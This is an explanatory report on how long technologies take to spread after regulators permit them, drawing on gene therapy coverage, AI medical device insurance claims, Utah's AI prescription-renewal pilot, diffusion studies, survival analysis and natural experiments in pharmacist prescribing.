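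The largest public experiment is the Cell and Gene Therapy Access Model, which covers Casgevy and Lyfgenia. The US government negotiated with both makers on behalf of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Medicaid covers at least half of Americans with sickle cell disease. The makers pay rebates that depend on how patients fare, under confidential terms, and help pay for fertility preservation. States could join from January 2025, and 33 did, along with Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. Medicaid already had to cover most FDA-approved drugs, so the scheme mainly changed what states pay and made the rules for approving each patient more uniform.

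By the end of 2025, about 90% of eligible American patients had access to Casgevy through an insurer, according to Vertex. Only 64 people worldwide received it that year, so lack of coverage can't have been the main obstacle in the United States. Infusions rose sharply in 2026, after most states had joined the scheme. But infusion comes about 11 months after cell collection, so many of the patients treated in 2026 had given their cells in 2025, and some may have started before their state joined.

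## AI in medicine: authorisations compared with recorded use

Medical software ought to spread more easily than a gene therapy, because a hospital can install it without collecting cells or reserving transplant beds. Between 1995 and December 2025 the FDA authorised about 1,430 AI devices, most of them programs that analyse medical images. An authorisation lets a company sell its product but doesn't show how often doctors use it. The best public evidence of that comes from insurance claims.

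### What claims count and what they miss

American doctors bill insurers for each service using a code from Current Procedural Terminology, a list that the American Medical Association maintains. New services usually start with a temporary code, which lets the association see whether doctors use them. After five years, it decides whether to make the code permanent. A code makes a service countable but doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it, and many temporary codes have no national Medicare price.

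Most authorised AI devices have no billing code of their own. A hospital may pay a yearly subscription for a program that moves urgent scans to the top of the queue, or get the software as part of a new scanner. Neither produces a claim. Claims data also exclude AI that needs no authorisation, such as note-taking software and the general-purpose chatbots that some doctors consult. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade site, puts adoption of AI note-taking at 79%, probably meaning the share of organisations that use it at all. Low claim counts are therefore good evidence of low use only for products that depend on a payment for each use.

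### The first national count

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, made the first such count. They searched insurers' policies and the association's lists for codes that applied only to AI products and found 32, covering 16 procedures, at a time when the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices. They then looked for those codes in 16 billion claims from January 2015 to June 2023, mostly for people under 65 with commercial insurance.

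| Procedure | Code in force from | Claims | Price per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-flow analysis of the heart's arteries from a CT scan | January 2018 | 67,306 | $930.34 (Medicare) |
| Eye screening for people with diabetes | January 2021 | 15,097 | $45.36 (Medicare) |
| Measurement of plaque in the heart's arteries | January 2021 | 4,459 | $371.55 (median, one private insurer) |
| Analysis of liver MRI scans | January 2021 | 2,428 | $692.91 (median, the same insurer) |
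| Each of the other 12 | Mostly 2021 or later | 1,000 or fewer | Varies |

The 16 procedures together produced at most about 101,000 claims, or six in every million claims. Blood-flow analysis, sold mainly by HeartFlow, accounted for at least two thirds of them. Two procedures appeared once each and two never appeared. Use was somewhat concentrated in cities and high-income areas.

Half of the procedures had had their codes for about a year or less, so their low counts don't show that doctors had rejected them. Wu and colleagues describe growth in most procedures as exponential.

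### Later counts, and how often insurers paid

Two later studies span 2018 to 2023. The first, which Morton summarises in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, is about radiologists treating patients in traditional Medicare. It covers 23 AI services that Medicare had approved for payment at some point in those years. Radiologists billed for 83,392 uses, and Medicare paid for 39,535 of them, or 47%. The "one-third" in the headline is the share by dollar value, as Medicare paid $8 million and refused $16.4 million.

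Radiologists billed for 1,507 uses in 2018 and 53,586 in 2023. Medicare paid for only 32% of the 2023 uses, down from 76% of those billed in the previous five years (calculated by subtracting 2023 from the totals). Blood-flow analysis made up 91% of all paid uses, so the most likely explanation is that radiologists began billing for newer services before Medicare's regional contractors had agreed to cover them. The researchers could not see why Medicare refused payment.

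*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counted paid uses among 16 million adults with commercial insurance. It found 14,133 uses by 8,272 patients, or about one adult in 1,900 over six years. Blood-flow analysis again accounted for most uses (75%). The study includes only services that insurers paid for, so it does not show how often they refused to pay.

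Both studies also found fast growth. Annual paid uses rose from 424 to 17,014 in the Medicare study, doubling roughly every 11 months, and from 335 to 6,939 in the commercial study, doubling roughly every 14 months.

### One product, from authorisation to use

The eye-screening system in the table is LumineticsCore, originally called IDx-DR. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas. The software then either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year, and no doctor has to interpret the pictures.

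The FDA authorised the system in April 2018. (Wu and colleagues give 12 January, which is probably when the company applied.) In the trial that supported the decision, the software flagged 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 90% of those who did not. The system was the first of its kind that could reach a diagnosis without a doctor, so its authorisation was an obvious time to predict that screening would change rapidly.

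A billing code for this kind of test came into force in January 2021, almost three years later. Over the next 29 months it appeared on 15,097 claims. Wu and colleagues estimate that their database holds about 40% of American claims, which suggests roughly 38,000 tests nationally, or 16,000 a year. About 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, so the system tested about 0.05% of them a year. This estimate is rough because the database includes few older people, but the share would still be only 0.2% if the true number of tests were four times as high.

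Zhang and colleagues' figures also imply that eye screening's adoption lag to 1% of people with diabetes was more than five years. Among 16 million adults, they counted 3,558 paid uses over six years for all the services they tracked other than blood-flow analysis, so eye screening can't have exceeded that number.

Lack of legal permission was no longer the main limit on use after April 2018. The missing code was an obstacle until 2021, and the low price probably remained one. A clinic that tests five patients a week at $45.36 each takes in about $11,800 a year, which must pay for the camera, the software and staff time. Blood-flow analysis earns about 20 times as much per use, but it also had a code three years sooner, so price can't explain the whole difference in volume.

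An older kind of software, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms, spread much faster once payment was in place. The FDA approved the first such program in 1998, and Medicare soon began paying extra when radiologists used one. By 2008 radiologists were using these programs for about three quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms. They already had the images, needed no new patients, and were paid for each use. Wu and colleagues note that later research found no tangible benefit to women.

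### Utah's permission to renew prescriptions

Utah's experiment with AI prescribing is too recent to provide a measured adoption lag. In January 2026 the state announced that a program made by Doctronic could renew prescriptions. The legal basis was a regulatory sandbox run by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties signed in October 2025. Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice for 12 months from 24 October while Doctronic's program renewed prescriptions for Utah residents. The state can cancel the agreement at any time, and patients keep their right to sue.

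The program may renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and over-the-counter products such as ibuprofen and melatonin. The program may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The program checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in her health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

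The agreement widens the program's independence in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals every month.

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing wrote in an April 2026 letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, that the program must show consistent safety in the first phase before the second can begin.

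Some news coverage described the third phase as if it had already started. In July 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the state had let a chatbot renew prescriptions "without a doctor", but a doctor was still approving every renewal at that point. Doctronic's program saved patients a visit but did not save doctors the review, which would have to end for the service to become much cheaper than a human one.

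### The first five months

Utah published results for the pilot's first five months in a data sheet, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were unnecessary.

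Some reports give the agreement rate as 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. A second doctor reviewed the cases the first had questioned, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the program recommended one. Out of 100 requests, then, the program recommended about 72 renewals, of which the first doctor accepted 65 or 66 and the second accepted about four more. Both doctors had doubts about the other two.

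The 91% figure better measures how often the program would have acted against a doctor's first judgement, but doctors also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with the program about as often as they agreed with each other. All of these doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

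Utah set a stricter test for a second company, Legion Health. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that the company received approval to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. Legion's doctors must agree with the program more than 98% of the time over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's safety protocol lists the measures to track but sets no pass mark. Neither of Doctronic's agreement rates would meet Legion's first threshold.

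About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. The safety result is evidence only against frequent harm, because even 250 patients without a serious incident would be consistent with a true rate as high as 1.2% (three divided by 250). Doctors were also there to catch mistakes before the pharmacy received the prescription.

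Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Either fewer than 250 patients had completed a renewal by then, or the state had continued advance review by doctors beyond that number. The 12-month agreement was due to end on 24 October 2026 unless the state extended it.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the request. The board had learned of the pilot only after it had started. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new interaction, and that patients who renew without a doctor may stay on outdated treatment for years.

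The state refused the next day, mainly because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That addresses the objection for the first phase but not for the third. The board is advisory and couldn't stop the pilot, though the state later set up a joint working group with it. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence.

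The objections led to tighter conditions. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and the state later removed one drug. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

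Federal law is a separate risk. A state can waive only its own rules, as the law professor Sara Gerke points out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and a prescribing program might count as a medical device that needs FDA authorisation. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA keeping to that position, which it could change even if Utah's law stays the same.

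### How much the pilot could lawfully reach

Utah has about 3.5 million people, or 1% of the US population. If the listed drugs account for 70% of renewals, the pilot could handle at most 0.7% of American renewals (1% × 70%). The 70% is a guess, but the list includes many of the country's most common prescriptions. The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because Utah's population is young.

The ceiling is far lower during the first two phases if the state keeps to the planned patient numbers. The first two rows below show the pilot's patients as a share of the roughly 170 million Americans who take a prescription drug in a given month. The other rows show shares of renewals, and the last two also include states that Doctronic has talked to or that have similar sandboxes.

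| Extent of permission | Adoption ceiling |
|---|---|
| Phase one in Utah (250 patients) | 0.00015% |
| Phases one and two in Utah (1,250 patients) | 0.0007% |
| Phase three in Utah | 0.7% |
| Phase three in Utah, Arizona and Wyoming | 2.4% |
| Phase three in those states and Texas | 9% |

The start of phase three would raise the ceiling about a thousandfold, so a forecaster could learn much more from it than from the January announcement. Even then, Doctronic would need permission in another state to reach 1% of American renewals, and four states together would leave it just short of 10%.

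Demand would probably fall well below the ceiling. Many doctors already approve renewals without seeing the patient, and Utah's pharmacists can dispense an emergency supply, often for 30 days, on their own authority. The service would be most helpful to patients with no regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults according to the state's memorandum. If they were the only users, and needed renewals as often as everyone else, phase three in Utah would reach about 0.15% of the national total.

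Utah has kept granting permissions. In autumn 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its program can issue initial prescriptions for acne creams. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients and checks them daily for the next 500. The state had also approved a pilot by August AI to renew routine prescriptions, but it had not begun by October. The state had about 40 more proposals to assess.

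## Studies of many technologies: how long adoption takes and what predicts it

Adoption lags range from weeks for telemedicine to more than a decade for robotaxis, so they are little help in forecasting the lag for the next technology. Studies of many technologies provide a larger reference class, although many of the products they cover, such as dishwashers, never needed a regulator's permission.

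### Lags from invention and from first sale

*Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) lists the dates of first sale and takeoff for 30 products in the United States, from the sewing machine to the optical disc drive. *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2014) gives a separate figure for each of its 16 technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates how long technologies took after their invention to reach each of 166 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends that approach to electric cars, solar and wind power, and mobile networks.

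| Study | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average, in years | Range, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayus and colleagues | 30 products | First sale | Takeoff | 14 | 2–37 |
| Bento and Wilson | 16 energy technologies | First continuing commercial production | 2.5% of potential users | 22 | 4–85 |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 energy and consumer technologies | Invention | 20% of peak use | 32 (median) | 20–69 |
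| Comin and Hobijn | 15 technologies, 166 countries | Invention | Arrival in a country | 47 | Under 15 to about 100, by technology |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 technologies, 139 countries | Invention | Arrival in a country | 41 | 2–119, by technology |

A few very slow cases raise the averages. Half of the 30 American products took off within ten years of their first sale, but electric blankets took 37. The 85-year figure in the second row is for the stationary steam engine, and the other 15 energy technologies averaged about 18 years.

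Takeoff comes well before wide use. Bayus and colleagues date the takeoff of American mobile phone sales to 1986, three years after the first sale. Gross and colleagues found that the number of phones in use did not reach 20% of its peak until 1999. Early sales can also be a poor guide to later sales. Personal computers had been on the market for eight years when sales nearly quadrupled in 1982, to more than 3 million.

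The lags between countries are harder to interpret, because old records rarely show when a country first used a technology. Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how use grew later, since growth in their model is steepest just after a technology arrives. A country where use is still climbing steeply probably started later than one where it has flattened. For steam and motor ships, this method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

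The method often fails. Comin and Hobijn kept only 836 of their 1,278 estimates, and most of the rejected ones implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average lag of 45 years instead of 47.

The date a technology arrives in a country is also a poor guide to how much people go on to use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) therefore estimates the date of arrival and the intensity of use separately, for 25 technologies. Fink and colleagues estimate that the average intensity in developing economies is 53% of the level in advanced ones. A country can have a short lag in these studies and still be far from large-scale use.

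### Why a lag from invention can't replace a lag from permission

Permission can come at almost any point between a technology's invention and its wide use. Modern gas turbines took five years to spread in the UK after the moratorium ended, but 46 years if counted from their invention. Driverless cars and gene therapies were first permitted years before they worked reliably, so their lag from permission includes much of their development.

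A forecaster also can't convert one lag into the other by subtracting a standard number of years. Gross and colleagues divided each lag into the years before and after the product's introduction to the market. The median was 18 years for both stages, but a short first stage did not mean a short second one. Compact fluorescent bulbs took 5 years to reach the market and another 27 to spread, while video recorders took 19 years and then 8.

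As with wind power, the invention date can be a matter of choice. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) note in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* that the zipper was first patented in 1893 and the modern version in 1913. Sales took off in the 1930s without any regulator being involved, so the lag was roughly 40 years from the first patent or 20 from the second.

The 32-year median would usually give too long a forecast for a product that already works when a regulator approves it. First sale is a closer substitute for permission, at least for products that a company can sell as soon as they are approved.

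### From FDA authorisation to Medicare coverage

Sexton, Perl and colleagues (2023), in *Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration to Medicare*, measured time from legal authorisation. They checked what Medicare had done by the end of 2022 about each of 281 medical devices and diagnostic tests that the FDA had authorised between 2016 and 2019, nearly all through the two routes it uses for its most novel products.

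| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare does not pay for it directly | 110 | Surgical sealants, hospital equipment, hearing aids |
| Existing codes and coverage already applied | 107 | New stents, tests for viral infections |
| Needed new coverage | 64 | Products with only a temporary or miscellaneous billing code |

The study's standard for coverage was low. A product met it if Medicare issued a favourable national decision, if at least three of its seven regional contractors did so, or if the product received its own permanent billing code. Only 28 of the 64 novel products had met it by the end of 2022. Of these, 22 had a new code and 14 had a formal decision; eight had both. The fastest took 91 days and the slowest about seven years.

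Sexton and colleagues estimated a median of 5.7 years from authorisation to coverage. The 90% confidence interval has a lower bound of 4.4 years but no upper bound, because too few products had reached coverage to estimate one.

That median of 5.7 years applies only to products that needed new coverage. Of the 171 that Medicare could pay for directly, 107 (63%) had a route to payment from the day of authorisation, so the median delay for the whole group was zero. Before using the 5.7-year figure, a forecaster needs to know whether a product fits an existing billing code. The sample also leaves out software outside Medicare's benefit categories and most of the devices the FDA clears each year, which closely resemble older ones.

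Products that depend on Medicare will usually take longer to reach scaled deployment than to get coverage. For example, use of the AI eye-screening system remained rare after it got its billing code.

Some of the delay may be worthwhile, because trials for the FDA often include few patients of Medicare age. In January 2021 Medicare published a rule that would have covered certain breakthrough devices for up to four years, starting as soon as the FDA authorised them. Medicare repealed the rule before it took effect, partly because evidence about Medicare patients was missing, according to *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices*.

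Private insurers respond much faster when the FDA changes what an existing drug is for. Enright, Beinfeld and colleagues (2026), in *The timeliness of health plan drug coverage policy changes to FDA label*, followed 17 large insurers after 87 changes to the patient groups listed on drug labels. About a third of the insurers' policies needed no revision. The other 858 took a median of 29.7 weeks to match the new label, though 22% had still not changed after two years. When the FDA approved an existing drug for another disease, insurers took a median of 13.4 weeks to issue a policy. In both cases the insurer already knew the drug and had a way to pay for it.

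### Censoring and the Kaplan–Meier estimate

Sexton and colleagues could estimate a median time to coverage even though fewer than half of the 64 novel products had coverage when the study ended. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which statisticians developed for medical trials in which some patients are still alive at the end. The method uses data from censored cases, here the products without coverage, whose full lag is not yet known.

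Suppose regulators authorise five devices in different years, and a study follows all five until the same day. Device A gets coverage after one year, B after three and D after five. When the study ends, C has waited four years without coverage and E has waited six. Only at the moments when a device gets coverage, the method calculates the fraction of those still waiting that remained uncovered.

| Years since authorisation | Devices still waiting and under observation | Newly covered | Share still uncovered |
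|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | A | 4/5 = 80% |
| 3 | 4 | B | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 5 | 2 | D | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

Device C counts among those waiting at years one and three, then drops out of the calculation because its outcome in year five is unknown. In general, if *d* of the *n* devices still waiting get coverage at some moment, the share still uncovered is multiplied by (1 − *d*/*n*). The estimated median is the first time that share falls to half or less, which here is five years.

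Averaging only the three successes gives three years, which is too low because slow devices are the most likely to still lack coverage when a study ends. Treating C and E as if they got coverage on the last day gives an average of 3.8 years, which is still too low because both will take longer.

The same gap appears in the real data. Of the 28 successful products, 16 or 18 had coverage within three years (the paper gives both figures), so the median among the successes was under three years, about half the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

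Counting every unfinished case as a failure produces the opposite error. Sexton and colleagues report that 40.6% of the novel products had coverage within five years, but that is a simple share of all 64, including products authorised in 2018 or 2019 that had not yet had five years to gain coverage. In the invented example, the simple share after five years is 60%, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 70%.

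Censoring also affects the study of energy and consumer technologies. Gross and colleagues included LED lights at 24 years, the time since their invention, although LEDs had not yet met the study's definition of wide use and made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016. Applying the Kaplan–Meier method to the same 13 technologies, with LEDs censored at 24 years, raises the median from 32 years to 39. The median is imprecise because the sample is so small that the treatment of one technology can change it by seven years.

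The method assumes that cases which drop out had the same prospects as those that researchers could follow for longer. If Medicare had become slower after 2019, for example, that assumption would be wrong and the estimate would be too optimistic about the later products.

### Permissions that led nowhere

Kaplan–Meier can correct for unfinished cases only if they are in the sample. A list of well-known technologies leaves out those that failed or stalled, a problem called *survivorship*. The 30 American products all became successful markets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, so they have the same bias as Gross and colleagues' hand-picked successes. Such a list would not include the gene therapy Glybera or the self-driving Honda Legend.

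Suppose regulators permit 100 technologies, 40 eventually reach 1% of their market, and 20 of those do so within ten years. A newly permitted technology then has a 20% chance of reaching 1% within ten years, but a forecaster who studies only the 40 successes will conclude that the chance is 50%.

Energy research gives some evidence of how often adoption stalls. The International Energy Agency tracks 640 technologies, including individual designs and components. About 115 of them are commercially available but not in significant use, and almost 80 of those have been available for more than five years, according to its *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026). Of the technologies that had reached the market by 2020, only 20% have since moved to growing deployment. Commercial availability differs from legal permission, but forecasters are tempted to assume after either one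 that the main obstacles to adoption are gone.

The IEA mostly blames weak demand. Companies have little reason to buy equipment that captures carbon dioxide, for instance, unless a government charges them for their emissions or pays them to emit less. For some electricity-grid technologies, the obstacle is regulation that discourages network operators from taking any risk.

Some of the stalled technologies may still spread. Electric bicycles went on sale in China around 1970 and did not reach 2.5% of their potential market until 2005, by Bento and Wilson's count.

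### What predicts a shorter lag

The best-supported predictor of adoption time is how well a technology fits what already exists. Bento and Wilson found significantly shorter early phases for direct substitutes than for technologies that needed new infrastructure and habits, although they grouped the technologies by their own judgement. In Gross and colleagues' sample, the median time from invention to wide use was 27 years for replacement products and 35.5 years for entirely new ones. The clearest case is the 107 devices that fit Medicare's existing codes and so avoided the coverage delay altogether.

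The same pattern may explain why researchers disagree about how fast energy systems can change. The energy scholar Sovacool, whose argument Gross and colleagues review, pointed to rapid shifts to nuclear power in France and to better cooking stoves in rural China. Grubler and others replied that the quick cases were mostly replacements, technologies already in use elsewhere, or products with obvious benefits to the buyer.

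Sexton and colleagues compared the 64 novel products on three traits, and company size made the largest difference to Medicare coverage. The group sizes below are calculated from their percentages.

| Trait | Group | Covered within 3 years | Covered within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 200 or more employees (28 products) | 36% | 68% |
| Manufacturer | Fewer than 200 employees (36) | 17% | 19% |
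| Type of product | Treatments for short-term use (13) | 38% | 62% |
| Type of product | Laboratory tests (18) | 39% | 56% |
| Type of product | Diagnostic devices (15) | 20% | 27% |
| Type of product | Long-term treatments (18) | 6% | 22% |
| Evidence at authorisation | Highest grade (39) | 26% | 49% |
| Evidence at authorisation | Lower grade (25) | 24% | 28% |

Large companies can pay for extra studies and for staff who know Medicare's procedures. Laboratory tests may have gained coverage quickly because one programme makes decisions about molecular tests for several Medicare regions at once. The researchers tested each trait separately, so they can't rule out that large companies simply made more of the products that Medicare covers quickly.

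Products with stronger evidence at authorisation did not get Medicare coverage significantly sooner. After five years, the share covered was still 21 percentage points higher among products with better trials. A real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance in a sample of 64, so the result is weak support for the view that evidence doesn't matter to Medicare.

Bayus and colleagues also found a link with company size, with faster price cuts in new markets where large firms were present. Price cuts and insurance coverage are different enough outcomes that the two results only loosely confirm each other.

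Cost per unit is another recurring predictor, but higher cost does not always mean slower adoption. Gross and colleagues attribute the car's slow spread partly to its price, since most families could not afford one until incomes rose. Power stations and other generating technologies took a median of 43 years from invention to wide use, compared with 27 for products that households and businesses buy. Yet Bento and Wilson found some of the shortest early phases among the largest and most expensive units, including jet aircraft (7 years) and nuclear plants (13). Their explanation, which is based on only three technologies, is that armed forces in the Second World War wanted such technologies at almost any price.

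Researchers also disagree about how much falling prices affect takeoff. Golder and Tellis found in 1997 that price cuts brought an earlier takeoff for 31 household products. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* instead found that the entry of new firms explained takeoff dates better than price or any other factor it tested. The paper argues that competitors create demand by improving a crude first product.

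Bayus and colleagues then modelled firm entry and prices together. New firms pushed prices down, but fast-falling prices discouraged further firms from entering, so a deep early price cut could delay takeoff. Both papers on firm entry cover 30 American markets and share two authors, so their findings are not independent. Firms also enter markets they expect to grow, so a rush of entrants may be partly a sign of a coming takeoff rather than its cause.

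Newer technologies seem to spread faster. Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later than another took 4.3 fewer years on average to reach a country, and that this trend began long before computers. Among the 30 American products, those first sold before 1940 took an average of 18 years to take off, and later ones took about 10. The energy data are less clear. Bento and Wilson found no steady acceleration since the eighteenth century, though one of their tests showed shorter early phases after the Second World War.

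Part of the apparent acceleration comes from how researchers measured it. The shortest lag in Fink and colleagues' study is two years, for 4G mobile networks. They measure 4G's lag from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, but solar power's from a laboratory cell in 1954. They also count people who live within range of a 4G signal, whether or not they use it. And because the data end in 2023, no country's 4G lag could exceed 14 years.

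Several other predictors each come from a single study. Bayus and colleagues found that growth in patents drew more firms into a new market. Enright and colleagues found that insurers that had not yet updated a policy were 76% more likely at any given time to do so for drugs that patients take themselves than for drugs that a doctor gives. They were also 30% more likely to follow the FDA when it narrowed a drug's approved use than when it widened it. Insurers appeared to update policies faster for cancer drugs in the main analysis, but when the effect was allowed to vary over time, they were slower in the early months.

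In Fink and colleagues' data on many countries, differences between technologies explain 58% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries explain 28%. A forecaster is therefore likely to get a better starting point from a similar technology in another country than from a different technology in the same country.

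## Natural experiments: what happened when a legal restriction was lifted

Comparing many technologies can show which traits tend to go with a short lag, but not whether the law was holding back a particular product. A change in the law can show this if it affects only some places or comes so suddenly that little else changes at the same time.

*Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment as an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some groups to a change and not others, or exposes them to different degrees. Its example is Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, which began in 2018. England had no such policy, so researchers could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths in the two countries.

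Suppose a service has 2% of the market in each of two states. One state lifts a restriction and the other keeps it. A year later, the service's share is 9% in the first state and 5% in the second. The first state gained seven percentage points, but three would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect of the law is four points. This method, *difference in differences*, assumes that use would have grown by the same amount in both states without the change in the law. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this assumption parallel trends.

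When a law changes everywhere at once, researchers have no unaffected state to compare. They can instead take many measurements before and after the change and check whether the trend jumps or changes slope, a method called *interrupted time series*. But anything else that happened in the same month could also explain a jump.

### Contraception from California's pharmacists

In 2013 California passed a law letting trained pharmacists prescribe hormonal contraceptives such as the pill, which had previously required a visit to a doctor or clinic. Pharmacists could not begin prescribing them until April 2016.

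Two research teams then phoned pharmacies, posing as customers, and asked whether they offered the service. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours the policy, reports both surveys and a later one in San Francisco in *Pharmacist Uptake of Autonomous Hormonal Contraceptive Prescribing*. California Health Report's *Pharmacists Can Now Prescribe Birth Control, But Few Do* (2019) gives an update from the larger of the two teams. Azad, Su and colleagues phoned every relevant pharmacy in a largely rural region for *Pharmacist furnishing of hormonal contraception in California’s Central Valley* (2024).

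| Date | Area | Pharmacies contacted | Share offering the service | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to April 2017 | California | 457 | 5.1% | R Street Institute |
| February to April 2017 | California | 1,008 | 11.1% | R Street Institute |
| 2018 | California | Not given | About 15% | California Health Report |
| 2020 | San Francisco | Not given | 19% | R Street Institute |
| February to April 2023 | Central Valley | 576 | 13% | Azad and colleagues |

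The first two results differ by more than chance can explain in samples of that size, so the teams probably chose or questioned pharmacies differently. By either figure, about nine in ten pharmacies did not offer the service a year after it became legal.

Use was much lower than availability. In the Central Valley, 88 pharmacies said by phone that they offered the service, but visits confirmed only 75. Of the 24 that gave Azad and colleagues a count, nine had never written a contraceptive prescription, 14 wrote 20 or fewer a year and one wrote about one a day, for a total of at most about 650 a year. Pharmacies in the study filled an average of 124 contraceptive prescriptions from doctors a week, which would be about 155,000 a year for 24 pharmacies. Seven years after first permission, pharmacists were writing at most about 0.4% of contraceptive prescriptions, even in pharmacies that offered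 the service.

*Willingness of Pharmacists to Prescribe Medication Abortion in California* reports much higher availability, with 46.8% of surveyed community pharmacists saying their pharmacy prescribed contraception. The survey counts pharmacists instead of pharmacies, so large stores count for more, and pharmacists interested in prescribing may have been more likely to answer.

Before the law changed, pharmacists wrote almost no contraceptive prescriptions, so the few they now write are clearly due to the law. Among other states that made the same change, 28% of retail pharmacies in Utah and 19% in New Mexico offered the service about a year after their rules took effect. Oregon started in 2016, as California did, and an estimated 46% of its pharmacists had prescribed contraception within three years. After two years, pharmacists there wrote 10% of new prescriptions for pills and patches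 under Medicaid, but only 0.3% of all pill prescriptions once refills and renewals were included.

Money is the most obvious explanation for California's slow start, but it does not seem to account for all of it. Insurers there had to cover the contraceptive but not the pharmacist's time, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Tracking the Implementation of a California Law Allowing Pharmacists to Prescribe*. About two thirds of the pharmacies offering the service charged a fee, typically $45. Yet participation was higher in Utah, where nearly all the pharmacies offering the service charged a fee. California's Medicaid programme was due to start paying for consultations by 2021, but in 2023 availability in the Central Valley was no higher than it had been statewide in 2018.

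Low awareness probably also mattered. In one Central Valley county, only 31% of people knew that pharmacists could prescribe contraception. Anu Gomez, who led the larger 2017 survey, told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that "it's hard to have demand for a service that doesn't exist". Oregon's greater investment in outreach may explain part of its lead. Many customers also had little need for the service. Most people who got a prescription from supermarket pharmacists in California and Oregon had seen a primary care provider in the past year and used hormonal contraception before.

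### Buprenorphine without the special licence

Until January 2023, American clinicians needed a special federal licence, the X-waiver, to prescribe buprenorphine for opioid addiction. *At a Crossroads* describes how the government widened this permission in steps. Each licensed doctor could at first treat only 30 patients, then 100, and later 275. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants became eligible in 2016, and from April 2021 anyone treating 30 patients or fewer could skip the eight-hour training course.

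Only 6% of doctors held the licence needed to prescribe buprenorphine before that requirement ended, according to *Changes in Buprenorphine Prescribing in Community Health Centers*. From 12 January 2023, every clinician who could prescribe controlled drugs could prescribe buprenorphine, with no cap on patients. The University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication* summarises a national study by Kao-Ping Chua and colleagues that covers the following year, and the Associated Press (2024) adds some of the study's totals.

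| Measure | December 2022 | December 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians prescribing buprenorphine | 42,100 | 53,600 | +27% |
| Patients filling prescriptions | About 830,000 | About 845,000 | +2% |
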